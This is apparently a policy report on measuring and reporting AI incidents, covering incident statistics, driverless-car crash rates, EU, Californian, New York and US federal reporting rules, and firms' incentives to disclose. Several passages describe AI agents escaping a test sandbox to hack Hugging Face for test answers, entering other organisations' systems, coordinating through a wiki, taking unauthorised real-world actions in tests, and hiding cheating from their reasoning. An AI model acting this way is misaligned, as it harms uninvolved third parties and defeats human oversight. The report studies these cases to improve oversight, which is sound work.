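*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* tried to classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on financial firms with at least 1,000 employees. In data from the telecoms company Verizon, breaches at these large firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Verizon did not know the firm's size for about 70% of the sector's breaches in each year, so the fall may only reflect which cases had that detail. None of the sources separated breaches that involved AI from those that did not, and the paper left these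 attacks unclassified.

It did the same for investment scams that use deepfakes. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. Only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but a victim may not know that the person on a video call was fake. Older surveys suggest that fewer than 5% of fraud victims complain to a government agency or consumer body. The AIID was no more help, since an LLM estimated that the database's matching entries for 2025 represented between 23 and 970,166 victims.

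Voice-clone fraud could be classified, but only with a weak measure of exposure. The paper used the number of people who might be targeted instead of the number whom fraudsters tried to deceive. The number of potential targets hardly changes, because the share of US adults who use the internet has been stable at about 96% since 2023. If fraudsters tripled their attempts and the number of victims doubled, harm per attempt would fall by a third, but harm per internet user would double.

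TIME reported that incidents involving malicious actors had risen eightfold since 2022, faster than any other type. The rise may well reflect a large increase in harm, but it cannot show whether there are more attempts, whether each attempt has become more effective, or whether journalists have become better at spotting AI in ordinary fraud.

The method can also fail for unintended harms when exposure data are missing. The paper could not classify wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition because nobody systematically counts searches by US state and local police, who run most of them.

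### Shares of news coverage

Comparing types of incident can reduce the effect of growing media attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's news reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time. It finds that some shares are increasing, some are declining and others come and go.

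If reporting on every theme doubles, each theme's share of reports stays the same, so a general surge of interest in AI does not look like a change in any particular risk. But a theme's share can fall while the harm grows. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports concern privacy one year, and 150 of 3,000 do the next. Privacy's share has halved from 10% to 5%, while the number of privacy reports has risen by half. If the chance of a harm being recorded stayed the same, privacy harms also rose by half. Because the shares add up to 100%, a wave of stories about deepfakes lowers the share of every other theme even if nothing about those themes has changed.

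The OECD also compares incidents with AI news as a whole. In a January 2026 conference presentation, OECD staff reported that incidents were rising in number but stable as a proportion of all AI-related events (OECD, 2026). By December, the OECD monitor's website said that incidents had fallen as a share of AI news. The two statements may cover different periods. AI news is a poor measure of AI use because it includes product launches, investments and share prices. A stock market boom could therefore lower the proportion of news about incidents even if AI systems were no safer.

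### Phases borrowed from public health

Health officials also have to act on case counts that are late and incomplete. In epidemics they often describe a disease by its phase instead of waiting for an exact infection rate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, published in April 2026, applies this idea to AI with six phases:

- no evidenced occurrence
- rare occurrence
- rapid expansion, without effective controls
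- endemic and unmitigated, meaning a persistently high level of harm
- endemic and mitigated
- rare and mitigated

The proposed procedure corrects the number of incidents for reporting delays, divides it by a measure of exposure and adjusts for public attention using Google search data. It then assigns a phase based on how high the result is and whether it is rising.

Driverless cars offered a good check because California requires companies testing them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year. The researchers assigned phases using the AIID's news-based incidents, and then again using the mandatory collision reports. The two sets of phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, which gives a score of 0.062 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AIID data put 54% of months in "no evidenced occurrence", while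 the collision reports put none there. Allowing for late news coverage made little difference.

The procedure also placed driverless cars in "rapid expansion" as of February 2025, a phase defined as incidents growing faster than use. This label is confusing because the paper attributes it to more cars being on the road, and its own figures show incidents per million miles falling, although the decline is small enough to be due to chance. The mileage records covered only December 2020 to November 2024, so much of the classification relied on raw incident counts.

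The paper concludes that experts should assign the phases, with the statistics as an aid. To show this could work, the researchers read the AIID's reports and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. Two matched important changes in the official data. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because people who know the industry's history would find those dates easily. A better test would use a type of incident with a less familiar history and experts who had not seen the official data.

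Deepfakes had no mileage to use, so the researchers measured exposure with GitHub stars, which developers use to bookmark software, for eight deepfake tools. They found that risk rose in March 2022, a year before incidents surged, and stayed high for the next 43 months. But stars show developers' interest in a tool, not how many fake videos people make with it. The researchers accept that their deepfake phases describe reporting relative to tool availability and do not measure the risk per use.

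Its six-phase rules classified deepfakes as "endemic and mitigated". The researchers chose "endemic and unmitigated" instead, because they knew of no outside intervention that had reduced the risk at a structural level. Their choice may be the better judgement, but the two labels would give a minister opposite impressions of whether existing controls work.

The press can pick up such judgements quickly. According to the paper, an AIID blog post in early 2026 called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later the Guardian reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

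The researchers acknowledge that the AIID is biased towards high-profile cases, that other analysts might draw the boundaries between phases differently, and that the number of phases has had little testing.

### An index built for insurers

Insurers need a measure of harm per unit of AI use, similar to deaths per mile driven. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to approximate this for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. They built one index of incidents and another of use, and set both to 1 in 2023.

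The incident index averages four series: AIID records involving generative or frontier AI, lawsuits about such systems, a series from OpenAI's disclosures, and one from Anthropic's. Both company series include reports of child sexual abuse material, and Anthropic's also includes the number of accounts it banned. The usage index combines the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, the number of messages sent to ChatGPT, the volume of text and other data AI models processed, and business spending on model access, with the spending given double weight.

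By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.77 and the usage index to 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to about 20% of their 2023 level. This ratio fell whichever single series was left out, to between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. It also fell in 35 of the 36 combinations that left out two series, and the exception came mainly from missing data for 2023.

This test shows that the result holds when individual series are removed, but it cannot detect a bias that most of them share. The ratio is harm per use multiplied by recording probability, and both may have fallen. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting outweighs the effect of greater media attention in the AIID. The database's editors add fewer than two incidents a day, so it could hardly have grown 19-fold to keep up with use. If the recording probability had halved, harm per use would have fallen to about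 39% of its earlier level instead of 20%.

The trend also depends on which measures of incidents and use are compared. AIID incidents per dollar of business spending on models fell by 91% from 2023 to 2025. The most closely matched measures came from a single company, OpenAI. Its moderation actions and reports rose 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while daily ChatGPT messages rose 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12%, though over one year instead of two. Even this ratio is hard to interpret, because a company that spends more on detection will find more violations.

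The researchers list many other problems. The index has only three annual data points and mixes actual harms with allegations and with misuse that companies blocked. Several series lack figures for 2023. The measures of use lean towards consumers, though the report is mainly about businesses and AI agents. Models that reason at length inflate the volume of processed text, as does Google's use of AI on ordinary searches. The researchers call the finding directional and say it does not show the absolute level of risk or how losses are distributed.

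The distribution of losses may matter more to an insurer than the average loss. The same report describes the worst cases becoming more serious, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. A hundred thousand trouble-free conversations would improve the ratio of incidents to use, but would not reduce what an insurer pays for a wrongful death.

### What mileage adds for driverless cars

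The evidence is much stronger when people count both crashes and miles. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* found 537 such crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which damaged property without injuring anyone. It estimated that driverless cars covered about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the estimated crash rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The paper's classification of this trend put a 91% weight on "mitigating".

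Even here, the mileage was partly an estimate. The paper scaled up figures from Waymo, the largest US operator, whose share of the industry it estimated at 49% by one measure and 68% by another. Using only one of these shares would put the 2025 rate at about 4.4 or 7.5 crashes per million miles, so the direction of the trend is the same with either.

A regulator cannot tell from a falling crash rate whether driverless cars are safer than the human drivers they replace. Waymo (2026) made that comparison for more than 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes involving any reported injury than human drivers in the same areas over the same period, regardless of who was at fault.

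Waymo later extended its data to about 271 million miles, up to June 2026, and reported 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The reduction was 55 crashes, which implies about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. Three more crashes would have lowered the reduction to about 90%. Crashes in which an airbag deployed give a steadier comparison because there were more of them. Waymo had about 78, and human drivers would have had about 435.

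Waymo made these comparisons itself and has an interest in the result. Its choice of human benchmark matters because crash rates differ between city streets and motorways, and from one neighbourhood to another. Human drivers can also settle a minor collision without reporting it, so the benchmark can miss some of these crashes. It is less likely to miss crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

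Waymo publishes its mileage for each city, and outsiders can check its crashes against reports to the regulator. Researchers studying chatbots and self-harm had nothing comparable, so they had to estimate the number of relevant conversations from a single percentage that OpenAI chose to publish.

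## Incident reports required or requested by governments

Reporting duties for general-purpose AI (models that can be used for many different tasks) are more recent than those for driverless cars. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, only China and the European Union had adopted duties for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California and New York have since passed reporting laws, and US federal agencies now ask developers to report voluntarily.

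The European and American rules stood as follows in December 2026.

| Regime | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (little practical effect before December 2027) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National market surveillance authorities | No routine publication |
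| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | Anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 |
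| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident, defined as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual report by that office |
| US federal practices (voluntary) | Organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents | Control incident or near miss | None | NIST and the National Security Agency | Whatever companies choose to release |

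### The European Union's two duties

Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score credit or help to run a power grid. The company that provides the system must report any "serious incident". Sidhu and colleagues list the harms that count: a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The provider has two days to report an infrastructure disruption, ten to report a death and 15 to report most other incidents.

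According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), these deadlines run from when the provider knows of a potentially serious incident and has found a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, not from the event itself. The provider must start investigating immediately, and can send an incomplete report first and a full one later. A company that investigates complaints slowly will therefore also report slowly, without necessarily missing a deadline.

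The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives early warning as the first aim of the reporting duty, so that authorities can spot harmful patterns while they are still developing. However, the AI Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices (Mondaq, *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light*). Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it probably has almost nothing to apply to until those dates.

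The guidance is unfinished too. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) dates the draft to 26 September 2025, with comments due by 7 November. The European Commission appears not to have issued a final version by December. It published a reporting template with the draft and expected both to be in use by August 2026.

The delay limits what policymakers can learn about credit scoring, which is one of the stand-alone high-risk uses. In the earlier illustration of unfair credit decisions, disclosure was the weakest of the six filters. Article 73 could improve disclosure, but not before the end of 2027.

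Article 55 is already in force. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models that the Act defines partly by how much computing was used to train them. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the requirement that providers of these models "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the models.

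The Act gives no number of days for this, so the deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* lists two of the deadlines, which run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident: five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The code also sets deadlines of two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure and ten for a death.

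### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Whether a particular model crosses that line can be hard for outsiders to establish. Since January 2026 these developers have had to report "critical safety incidents", of which the law recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
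- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model uses deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

"Catastrophic risk" has a high threshold. It means a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

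The hypothetical prescription agent that orders ten times the correct dose of a blood thinner shows how California's definition differs from the EU's. If two patients take the tablets and bleed badly, the EU's definition covers this as serious harm to health once the high-risk rules apply, provided the agent counts as high-risk. SB 53 almost certainly does not cover it, because nobody stole model weights, two injuries are far fewer than 50, and the agent deceived no one. The wrong dose looks much more like an ordinary mistake than a loss of control, though a lawyer might argue otherwise. California's reports will therefore include little everyday harm, however common it becomes, because the legislature designed the category for disasters and their precursors.

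According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act required reports of incidents involving at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the final version adopted California's definition. This should make reports to the two states comparable, although the deadline is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

California has published no totals, and the law does not yet require any. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of aggregated, anonymised information. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. If the first summary lists no incidents, it could mean that nothing serious happened, that the definition excluded the incidents that occurred, or that companies failed to notice or report them.

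### What Washington asks for

The federal government has relied mainly on requests. On 16 October 2026, the technical standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, which helps protect civilian networks and infrastructure from cyberattacks, issued ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. The document uses the term "super intelligence" throughout. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order tells agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence".

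The practices introduce the term "control incident". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes this as an event in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take, and so compromise the operator's limits on the task or human oversight measures. A control near miss stops short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, a control incident originates with the AI system. The damage need not involve hacking, so an agent that makes an unauthorised payment would qualify.

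This definition is broader than California's in that it does not require anyone to be hurt. But if an outsider plants hidden instructions in a web page and the agent follows them (a "prompt injection"), the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed and do not consider the event primarily a control incident.

According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies should first meet any legal duties, such as reporting cyberattacks to CISA, and then voluntarily send information about control incidents and near misses to a NIST centre and its NSA counterpart. They should also tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

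A White House task force has used stronger language, calling reporting a duty. This carries political weight but creates no legal obligation or penalty. Congress could create either. In the House, Representative Moran has proposed an AI Incident Reporting Act, and The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. Until such a bill passes, a developer that does not report a control incident breaks no federal rule specific to AI, though it may break other rules.

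### Testing the rules on the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, an agent used a previously unknown flaw to escape its isolated test environment on 9 July and reach the open internet. The models then broke into the production systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions.

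An AI system left its test environment and attacked a company uninvolved in the test, for a reason its developer had not intended. This is about as clear a warning as a government could hope to get, but nobody was hurt, and most of the reporting rules depend on whether harm occurred.

In California, the event resembles the third category, loss of control, but that category requires death or bodily injury. Theft of model weights also counts only if someone is injured as a result, and the event fell far short of a catastrophe. The remaining category is deception, and the models did get round OpenAI's controls. The exception for tests might not apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception. But a prosecutor would have to show that exploiting a software flaw is a "deceptive technique" against the developer, and that it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.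 Both points are arguable, and a company's lawyers could reasonably advise that no report was due. New York uses the same definition, but its law had not yet taken effect.

Article 73 of the EU Act did not apply either, because the high-risk rules were not in force and a model being tested for hacking ability is not one of the high-risk systems the Act lists. Whether Article 55 applied is less clear. The code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit well, but the Act's definition of a serious incident requires one of the listed harms, so the damage to Hugging Face's systems would have to count as serious harm to property or something similar. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

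Others doubt that the Act applied at all. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that experts therefore considered the Act inapplicable, while a Commission official thought it can apply when a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market. The official's reading fits the Act's purpose better, since the exemption seems to assume that a test stays inside the laboratory. No court has ruled on the question.

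According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials said at the end of July that OpenAI and Anthropic had nonetheless informed them of their incidents before these became public. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic had reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. That review is a good argument for sharing incident information quickly, because one company's report led another to search its records and find cases it had missed.

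Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that by October the Commission considered the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient and had demanded details of their security, outside evaluations and monitoring. The Commission could make such demands because its supervisory powers over general-purpose models had begun in August. According to The Next Web, California's attorney general was reportedly investigating the breach, and 15 US states had demanded that evidence be preserved. Such an investigation does not depend on whether SB 53 required a report.

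Two other OpenAI incidents show how much reporting depends on the company's own reading of the rules. OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the Commission about its agents' takeover of a German wiki. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that nobody died, no infrastructure failed, and a dormant wiki full of agents' messages falls far short of serious property damage. The Commission confirmed that it had the report but did not say when it arrived or under which article OpenAI had filed it. Later in September, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had sent no formal report about a separate security incident, RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*).

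So a case that probably fell below the threshold led to a formal report, while a security incident that may have been closer to the threshold did not. The number of formal reports therefore depends partly on legal judgements made inside OpenAI.

The Hugging Face breach is a clear example of a control incident under the federal guidance. But the guidance came out three months after the breach, and even now reporting would be voluntary for OpenAI.

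### Why near misses matter

Rules that require reports only when harm occurs leave regulators with very few events to learn from. Suppose the prescription agent made its 100 wrong orders in one year, and two of them injured patients. A regulator that receives reports only of serious harm would learn about only those two.

If the fault becomes twice as common the next year while use of the agent stays the same, there will be 200 wrong orders and four injured patients. The rise from two injuries to four is weak evidence of a change, because chance alone would produce four or more injuries about one year in seven even if the danger had stayed the same. The rise from 100 wrong orders to 200 is far too large to be chance. A regulator that receives near-miss reports would therefore know after one year that something had gone wrong, while a regulator that receives only injury reports might need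 several years and more injured patients to find out.

Near misses can also mislead. Their count may rise because companies have become better at logging them, just as it can with growing press attention. The errors that safeguards catch may also differ from those that get through. If the dose limit blocks every tenfold error but no twofold ones, reports of blocked tenfold orders would draw attention away from the twofold errors that do reach patients.

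Aviation and other high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. The EU's code of practice comes closest. Hennis notes that the Act never mentions near misses, but the code says companies should consider them when identifying risks, when deciding whether to reassess their whole safety framework, and when updating their report on a model. Some information about near misses should therefore reach the AI Office through updated model reports, but it will be in the company's own summary rather than a list that officials could count.

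Governments can also produce this kind of evidence themselves. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs. These ten cases are more than enough to show that such actions have happened, and none of the reporting laws above would have brought them to light unless someone had been seriously harmed.

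Ten out of 122 is about 8%, but testers generally choose tasks that could reveal a problem, while most customers' tasks are routine, so this is not the failure rate of AI agents in general. Tests also often involve models that are not yet on sale. The US practices focus particularly on unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, because those are what developers train and evaluate. Several runs may also repeat one scenario, so that a single weakness in the set-up produces several of the ten cases. Even for those tests, and assuming the runs were independent, 122 is few enough that the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

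If the 8% figure held for a company's products and its agents carried out a million tasks a day, 80,000 of those tasks would involve an unauthorised action, and customers would surely have noticed. If the real rate were one in 100,000, there would still be ten a day. To find out which rate is closer to the truth, a government would need to know how many tasks agents carry out in ordinary use and how many involve an unauthorised action, and only the companies have those counts.

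### What a report needs to contain

A regulator who reads that an AI agent ordered the wrong dose learns what happened but not how to prevent it. Many incident databases record no more than that. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes tracing an incident back through its chain of causes, a method based on aviation accident investigation.

Their framework has three types of cause. System factors stay the same wherever the agent is used: its training data and feedback, the training methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the scaffolding (the ordinary software that passes information between the model and its tools). Contextual factors belong to the particular occasion, such as an ambiguous request, a tool that has stopped working, or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to observe,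 understand, decide or act correctly. They come last in the causal chain, and one of the other factors has usually made them more likely.

Suppose the patient should get 5.0 mg of the blood thinner and the agent orders 50 mg. The decimal point could have been lost in at least three ways. The clinic's database may already have contained the wrong number, which would be a contextual factor. The scaffolding may have dropped the decimal point when it copied the record into the model's input, which would be a system factor and would probably affect other patients. Or the model may have received "5.0" and written "50", which would be a cognitive error.

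News coverage would be the same whether the record, the software or the model caused a dosing error, but an investigator can tell which by comparing what the database returned, what the model received and what it ordered. Without all three, the investigator can only guess which remedy is needed: correcting the record, repairing the software, or retraining the model and adding a check on doses.

Ezell and colleagues group the evidence investigators need under three headings. Activity logs record the agent's inputs, its actions and its "chain of thought", the written reasoning that many models produce before acting. System documentation describes how the developer built and configured the agent, and investigators may also need access to the system itself. Tool information covers which tools the agent could use and how they behaved. Some of this evidence belongs in the incident report, and developers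 and the businesses that run agents should keep the rest for investigators who ask for it. Investigators should interpret the chain of thought with caution, because the paper cites research in which models penalised for reasoning about cheating learned to hide the behaviour. Reasoning that looks innocent therefore does not rule out a less innocent explanation.

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by a security company executive, explains that in Anthropic's three cases, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet, while the models had been told that they were in an offline simulation. A log of the intrusions alone would look like a model breaking out to attack real companies. When the log includes the instructions, it looks much more like a model doing what the test asked on a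 network that its operators had set up wrongly. Officials worried about AI systems that defy their developers should draw different conclusions from the two versions.

The federal definition of a control incident depends on this kind of analysis, because an action counts only if neither the operator nor an attacker instructed it. A company often cannot know that until it has searched the logs for hidden instructions. A firm with poor logs could sincerely believe that it had suffered a prompt injection and had nothing to report. The TechRadar article also objects that excluding instructed actions leaves a blind spot for affected organisations, which suffer the same damage whoever instructed the agent. It counts roughly 30 disclosed cases of unauthorised actions at four AI companies between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. A simple remedy would be for companies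 to report first and determine afterwards whether the action was instructed, much as Article 73 allows an incomplete first report.

The federal practices set a fairly high standard for evidence. Companies should preserve model weights, test environments, network logs and the actions that safeguards rejected, and the logs should be time-stamped and hard to tamper with. People should verify key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them, because an agent's account of its own behaviour is not independent evidence. Records held by the organisation whose systems the agent entered are better evidence, since the agent is less likely to have been able to alter them.

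Investigators cannot always replace missing records by running the agent again. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 pointed out that AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, so an incident may not recur on demand. The AI Act partly addresses this problem for high-risk systems by prohibiting providers from altering a system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes before they inform the authorities. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's plans to revise its general guidance on incident response, possibly with a separate part for malfunctions and unintended actions, and to examine what AI systems should log.

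Even full records may not reveal what caused an incident. When an update made one of its models excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI had access to everything but could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause it. Detailed logs also contain users' private conversations, and the lawyers writing in the National Law Review warn that keeping so much data may conflict with companies' privacy and data-minimisation obligations. EU rules do not resolve this tension. Ezell and colleagues noted that a draft of the code called for a "chain of events" and a "root cause analysis" but did not say how to carry out the analysis or what information to base it on.

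### When no single system is at fault

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) raises a more basic objection, which is that the draft guidance on Article 73 assumes one AI system causes one incident on one occasion. Some harms arise when several systems react to each other. In Germany's fuel market, pricing algorithms responded to one another's prices and pushed them up without an agreement between the companies. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems cut the value of shares by nearly a trillion dollars within minutes.

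A provider's reporting deadline starts to run once it finds a causal link between its own system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If fuel companies' pricing algorithms together harmed every driver in the country, each company that checked its own algorithm would find that it had set a sensible price given what competitors were charging. No system would have malfunctioned, so it is quite possible that no deadline would start and the authority would receive no reports of the harm.

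The Act's wording leaves some room for these cases, because it covers incidents that a system leads to "directly or indirectly". The petrol pricing and share trading examples are weaker criticisms of Article 73 than they look, because neither is on the Act's list of high-risk uses and Article 73 would not cover them however the guidance were written. A better example from the article is false data fed into the networked AI systems that control a power grid, causing one outage after another, because grid control is on the list. Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidance to recognise explicitly that unexpected behaviour can come from interactions between systems, and the Commission has time to add this because the final text is apparently still unpublished. But the addition would not be enough unless someone also had the job of comparing reports from different providers.

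The German wiki case shows how such an incident might look under Article 55. Each of the agents' edits was trivial, and a company that reviewed them one at a time would have found nothing to report. The episode was worth reporting because there were thousands of edits, which the agents apparently used to coordinate. OpenAI could eventually work this out because all the agents were its own. If they had belonged to five companies, each company would have had a fifth of the logs and perhaps seen a few odd edits to an abandoned website.

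## Why companies and individuals report incidents or stay silent

A company that finds odd edits or wrong doses in its logs still has to decide whether to tell anyone. Even under a mandatory rule, it usually learns of the incident before anyone else and makes its own judgement about whether the rule applies. If it considers only money, it will report when:

cost of reporting < chance of being found out × extra cost of having concealed

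A company that reports an incident can bring on lawsuits and bad publicity that silence might have avoided. If it conceals the incident and the incident comes out anyway, it faces those losses plus others, such as a fine or the loss of customers who feel deceived.

Suppose the supplier of the prescription agent discovers that the agent sometimes orders ten times the correct dose. If the fault becomes public, lawsuits and lost customers will cost the supplier $10 million, plus another $20 million if it emerges that the supplier hid the fault. The chance that outsiders will find out is 10%. A public report therefore costs $10 million, while silence costs $3 million on average (10% of $30 million), so the supplier saves an average of $7 million by keeping quiet.

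A government could change that result in at least three ways.

| Situation | Cost of reporting | Expected extra cost of concealment | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $9 million | 10% × $20 million = $2 million | Silence |
| Outsiders find 40% of such faults | $6 million | 40% × $20 million = $8 million | Reporting |
| Concealment adds $100 million | $9 million | 10% × $100 million = $10 million | Reporting |
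| The report is confidential and courts cannot use it, but preparing it costs $1 million | $1 million | 10% × $20 million = $2 million | Reporting |

Better outside detection encourages reporting because it makes concealment riskier and leaves a company with less to lose by reporting, since the secret was less likely to last. If detection is poor, fines have to be very large to motivate reporting. SB 53 caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation. At a 10% chance of discovery, the expected fine is at most $100,000, so it would justify a report only if reporting cost less than that. For a large developer, lost trust and lawsuits probably matter much more than the fine.

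Many managers would report a dangerous fault even if doing so hurt their company. But a government that relies on reports should know when it is asking companies to act against their own interests.

Most of the evidence on these incentives comes from older industries. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim reviewed nine of them in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Fear of liability is one of the most common reasons people give for not reporting. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports. Some firms respond to the same fear by keeping fewer records, which makes discovery less likely and leaves investigators with less information.

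Vague rules make concealment easier, because a company can argue that it had no duty to report. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers, unsure which defect documents they had to give the US road safety regulator, denied that defects existed and sent confusing replies. One of them later recalled vehicles for the fault the regulator had identified. Similarly, some US states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, and companies then failed to report cases in which the thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

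### Why a careful company can look worse

Suppose two suppliers sell prescription agents, and each agent makes 100 dangerous errors a year. The first supplier checks its logs thoroughly, finds 60 errors and reports them all. The second barely looks, finds five and reports those. Both have reported every error they found, but a newspaper comparing the totals would conclude that the first agent was 12 times as dangerous.

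It is also safer for a company not to look for incidents than to hide them, since it is hard to punish a company for concealing an error it never found. Reporting deadlines that start when a company becomes aware of an incident do not encourage it to look. Anthropic found its three intrusions into other organisations' systems by searching its old test runs, and a company that had not searched would have had nothing to disclose.

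A regulator can partly correct for this by using incidents that come to light without the supplier's help. Suppose pharmacists independently report 20 errors by each agent. The careful supplier had already reported 12 of its 20, or 60%, and the careless one had reported one, or 5%. Dividing the total number of errors each supplier reported by these percentages gives 60 ÷ 0.60 = 100 and 5 ÷ 0.05 = 100, so the two agents are equally dangerous. This is the capture-recapture method again, and it has a similar weakness. Companies have most reason to report the errors that outsiders are likely to find anyway, so the check will tend to make a company look more candid, and its product safer, than they really are.

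### What other industries have tried

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System is the usual model for voluntary reporting. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff use it to report errors and near misses. NASA runs the system because it does not regulate airlines. It removes details that could identify the person reporting, and the aviation regulator cannot, with some exceptions, use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975 and, according to Wei and Heim, has revealed hazards that no other source had shown.

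The US railway regulator copied the design, and NASA runs that system too, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Confidentiality and a neutral host are evidently not enough if companies see no benefit in taking part. Wei and Heim doubt that a reporting system for AI would do much better, since AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. The industry also has almost no trade unions, which help to run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. A promise like NASA's would also protect AI companies less well than it protects pilots. Pilots mainly need to know that an honest report will not end their careers, while AI companies worry about lawsuits and competitors.

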